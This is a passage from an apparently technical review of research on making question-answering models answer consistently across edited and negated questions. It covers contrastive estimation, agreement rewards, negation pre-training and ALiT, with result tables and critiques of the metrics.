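| Ordinary, with the generated questions added | 84.9 | 76.7 | – | – |
| Unlikelihood added | 87.1 | 85.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 |
| Contrastive estimation added | 88.3 | 87.3 | 76.6 | 64.7 |

On HotpotQA, adding the edited questions to ordinary training raised consistency by 25.5 points, and contrastive estimation added another 10.6. The same editing rules produced the training and test bundles, so the model was trained on the same kinds of edits that appear in the test. But accuracy on unedited test questions also rose, from 70.8% to 77.1%.

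The ROPES gain is large, but the higher accuracy can account for all of it. If errors were independent, raising accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% would raise consistency on pairs by 15.5 points, and the actual rise was 12.6. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer fell only from 27.2% to 23.8%, while the share with both wrong fell from 20.7% to 11.5%. Johnson and Marasović found a relative consistency of 100% before and after, and they consider this a good way to improve consistency because accuracy and consistency rose without relative consistency falling. But relative consistency was already at its maximum, so it can't show whether the model became more consistent relative to its accuracy.

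On the official ROPES test set, which differs more from the training data, accuracy rose only from 56.7% to 60.5%. Dua and colleagues did not test the model on hand-written contrast sets, which would have shown whether it could handle other kinds of edits. The method also needs bundles of closely related examples. On Quoref, where they had to use the model's own alternative answers, accuracy barely changed (84.8% to 85.0%), because most of the alternatives were ungrammatical versions of its first choice.

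A program can also enforce consistency without further training. Given a comparison question, it generates the opposite question and gives each question a different one of the two candidate answers, choosing the assignment with the highest total score. This joint inference raised the ordinary model's F1 on the HotpotQA comparisons from 79 to 85.5, close to the 85.8 that contrastive estimation achieved without joint inference. Because the program gets both questions right or both wrong, its bundle consistency would equal its accuracy.

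### The same method on CondaQA

Johnson and Marasović tried contrastive estimation on CondaQA with two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2. The table shows some of their results on 196 bundles, in percent. "Mixed" means ordinary training had a weight of 0.33 and contrastive estimation a weight of 1.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bundle consistency | Scope consistency | Scope relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
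| Large | Ordinary | 67.2 | 27.0 | 42.9 | 17.1 |
| Large | Contrastive only | 67.4 | 28.6 | 40.3 | 20.1 |
| Large | Both, equal weights | 67.7 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 30.4 |
| Large | Mixed | 68.2 | 30.1 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| 3B | Ordinary | 75.6 | 44.4 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| 3B | Mixed | 76.5 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 79.3 |

Bundle consistency rose by at most about three points, or six of the 196 bundles, which could easily be chance. The test was big enough to detect a gain as large as the one on ROPES, which would have been about 25 bundles.

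Higher consistency sometimes came with lower relative consistency. In the 3B model, scope consistency rose by 2.6 points while relative scope consistency fell by 1.4. For the large model, adding ordinary training to contrastive estimation raised affirmative consistency from 43.4% to 44.4%, but relative consistency fell from 26.6% to 19.4%. Relative consistency also rose without any gain in consistency. With equal weights, the large model passed the same number of scope pairs as with ordinary training but got two fewer questions right, and its relative consistency rose from 17.1% to 30.4%. Because relative consistency can rise when a model makes more mistakes, it is a poor guide to whether a training method works.

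Johnson and Marasović do not explain why the gains were so much smaller than on ROPES. One possible reason is that CondaQA's bundles contain less contrast, since every ROPES pair has two different answers, while CondaQA's paraphrase edits and some of its other edits keep the original answer. CondaQA's training and test data contain the same three kinds of edit, so even a large gain would not have shown that the model could handle other kinds.

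### Rewarding agreement

Another approach rewards a model for giving compatible answers to related inputs, which doesn't always require gold answers. But the model can earn this reward by being consistently wrong.

Du, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Be Consistent! Improving Procedural Text Comprehension using Label Consistency*, describe an early way to train for consistency while reducing the risk that a model learns to agree with its own mistakes. Their system reads descriptions of a process and tracks what happens to the things involved, such as whether photosynthesis creates or destroys oxygen. Training penalises the system for drawing different conclusions from different descriptions of the same process, but only once its errors on a labelled description have fallen below a threshold. The system outperformed earlier ones on a benchmark for this task.

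*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to models that look up documents before answering. Training rewards a model when its answers to paraphrased questions share many words. For questions with long answers, the reward ignores accuracy, and only a small penalty for drifting from the original model discourages uniform but useless answers. *CC-LEARN* (2025) is closer to bundle consistency. The model writes one program to answer six similar questions and receives a single reward for the group. In one variant, it gets no accuracy reward unless at least four of the six answers are right.

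### Extra practice with negation

A model may also fail CondaQA's bundles because it learned too little about negation in the first place. Rezaei and Blanco therefore gave BERT and RoBERTa extra pre-training, which is training on general text before the model learns a particular task. They used pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences in two exercises:

- Given only the first sentence, predict whether the next one contains a negation.
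- Given two sentences, decide whether the second really follows the first. The false examples come from adding or removing a negation, so "It didn't display any images" becomes "It displayed some images" after a sentence about a blank computer screen.

Neither exercise needs human labels. A program reversed the sentences correctly in 96 of the 100 cases the researchers checked. Tan and Blanco later used only the first exercise, but with 214 negation cues instead of three, and included small Llama models.

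The table gives CondaQA scores, in percent, before and after the extra pre-training. BERT and RoBERTa were then trained on CondaQA, while the Llama models were not. The Tan and Blanco scores are for pre-training on affixal cues, such as "un-" and "-less", which worked best for these models.

| Study | Model | Accuracy | Bundle consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and Blanco | BERT-large, second exercise | 48.5 → 51.9 | 3.6 → 11.1 |
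| Rezaei and Blanco | RoBERTa-base, second exercise | 48.2 → 57.3 | 2.4 → 17.6 |
| Rezaei and Blanco | RoBERTa-large, both exercises | 64.9 → 68.3 | 29.6 → 34.8 |
| Tan and Blanco | BERT-large | 46.8 → 50.1 | 2.2 → 6.7 |
| Tan and Blanco | RoBERTa-large | 54.1 → 68.0 | 12.7 → 33.4 |
| Tan and Blanco | Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 → 50.1 | 2.1 → 3.3 |
| Tan and Blanco | Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 → 59.6 | 14.8 → 15.3 |

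The biggest gain is for RoBERTa-large in Tan and Blanco's study, but that model's final scores are nearly the same in both studies, and the main difference is in its starting scores. Measured against Rezaei and Blanco's untreated model, Tan and Blanco's gains would be about 3 points of accuracy and 4 of consistency instead of 14 and 21.

Tan and Blanco's control experiment supports the smaller figure. They gave the models the same amount of generic pre-training, in which the model judges whether two sentences without negation are consecutive. They report that this degraded performance, and it did for three of the four models. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, fell from 58.9% to 51.8% accuracy. But RoBERTa-large rose from 54.1% to 63.9%, about 70% of its gain from the negation exercise. That leaves about 4 points for practice with negation specifically, close to the 3.4 points in Rezaei and Blanco's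 study. The control has no consistency scores, so we don't know how much of the consistency gain is specific to negation.

The gains seem to carry over to other negation cues. Rezaei and Blanco's exercises used only "not", "n't" and "never", a small fraction of CondaQA's cues. After pre-training on affixal cues, Tan and Blanco's RoBERTa-large improved by 14.2 points on affixal cues, 13.5 on other single words and 14.8 on phrases. However, we would also expect an even improvement if most of it had nothing to do with negation. RoBERTa also trained afterwards on CondaQA, which has many kinds of cue and all three kinds of edit.

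The Llama models are a better test of carry-over because they had no such training, and they hardly improved. Llama 3.2 3B's scope consistency rose by half a point, to 30.6%. Its paraphrase consistency, which a model can raise by always giving the same answer, rose by 2.6 points, to 65.1%. Its accuracy fell slightly on the two rarest groups of cues, from 58.2% to 56.4% and from 54.6% to 53.3%. Reasoning before answering may help stronger models more than this kind of practice, since it helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal on Gu and Chen's logic questions.

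### Correcting confident answers more strongly

Models that repeat "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain often respond to the negation but adjust their predictions too little. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* proposes Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which trains models to make larger adjustments when they were more confident in their original answer.

ALiT works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logits for the original question and $\ell(x^{\text{neg}})$ those for the negated one. The method exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $\beta$:

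$$\tilde{\ell}(\beta) = \ell(x) + \beta\,[\ell(x^{\text{neg}}) - \ell(x)], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

It picks the smallest $\beta$ at which some other word beats the original answer by at least the original answer's margin over its closest rival. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the original question, a margin of 6. On the negated question they score 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". The negation lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 3, so each unit of $\beta$ closes the gap by 5 points. "Paris" has to go from 6 points behind to 6 ahead, so $\beta = 12/5 = 2.4$, and the target scores are 5.2 for "Madrid" and 11.2 for "Paris". If "Paris" had started at 8, the margin would be only 2 and the model's own adjustment would be enough, so $\beta$ would stay at 1.

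Training then pushes the model to match the target on negated questions and penalises changes to its predictions on the originals. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised training teaches a specific replacement answer, and direct preference optimisation teaches the model to prefer that replacement to the original. The table shows results on the five benchmarks not used in training. Diversity is 100% minus the most common answer's share of all answers, and general ability is an average over four unrelated tests.

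| Training | Answer changed (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) | Diversity (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.04 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.68 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 77.95 |
| Supervised | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 76.98 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.36 |

ALiT reduced repeated answers from 53% to 15% on these benchmarks, and from 42% to 3% on PopQA. The other methods changed slightly more answers, but each had a serious side effect. Unlikelihood training and direct preference optimisation often produced answers of the wrong type, such as a word that isn't a city when the question asks for one. Supervised training led models to give a few stock answers. ALiT lowered general ability by about a third of a point, which was less than two of the other methods but more than unlikelihood training.

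The paper also reports ALiT's change rate separately for questions whose original answer is the model's favourite answer to negated questions (40.2%) and for those where it isn't (67.1%). Both are well below the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, which would be impossible if all the rates were calculated on the same questions with the same weights, so the size of ALiT's effect on favourite answers is uncertain.

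ALiT's gains carried over to new subjects, including questions about images, but the test questions used the same four forms of negation as the training data ("not", "n't", "never" and "by no means"). The negation was always in the question and reversed its meaning. A model could do well by avoiding its first choice whenever one of these words appears. It would fail a question such as "Which city not far from Toledo is the capital of Spain?", where the answer is still Madrid. Training left accuracy on the original questions unchanged, but those questions contain no added negation, so this result doesn't rule out the shortcut. CondaQA's scope and paraphrase edits would be a better test.

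### Edits that the model has not practised

The most direct way to check whether gains carry over to new kinds of edit is to leave one kind out of training and test on it. On CondaQA, a model could train on paraphrase and scope edits and then be tested on affirmative ones. If its consistency rose only on the first two, it would have learned how those edits usually affect the answer, and its score on them would be little evidence that it understands negation. Gardner and colleagues keep contrast sets out of training data for the same reason. None of the CondaQA training studies reports such a test.

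Similar tests on other data have had mixed results. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), models trained on one kind of edit did very well on that kind but not always on others. On SNLI, models trained on inserted words handled replaced words or phrases much worse than models trained without edited examples. On BoolQ, models trained on negation edits did slightly worse than models trained without edited examples on both kinds of replacement.

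*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) found the opposite on factual questions. Some of its edits changed the subject of a question, and others changed what was asked about that subject. Training on either kind significantly improved results on the other. Both kinds change which fact the question asks for, which may be why the skill transferred.

Negation may transfer less easily. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) trained small models on logical formulas. The models got 94% of the formulas right in one test of unseen examples, but struggled with negated operators that were absent from training.

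Variety in the training edits seems to help. With the same amount of training data, the SNLI models did better on MNLI, a broader set of sentence pairs, when their examples covered more kinds of edit. However, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples improved results on new kinds of text, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples worked just as well. The edited examples sometimes made models worse on items designed to expose shortcuts.
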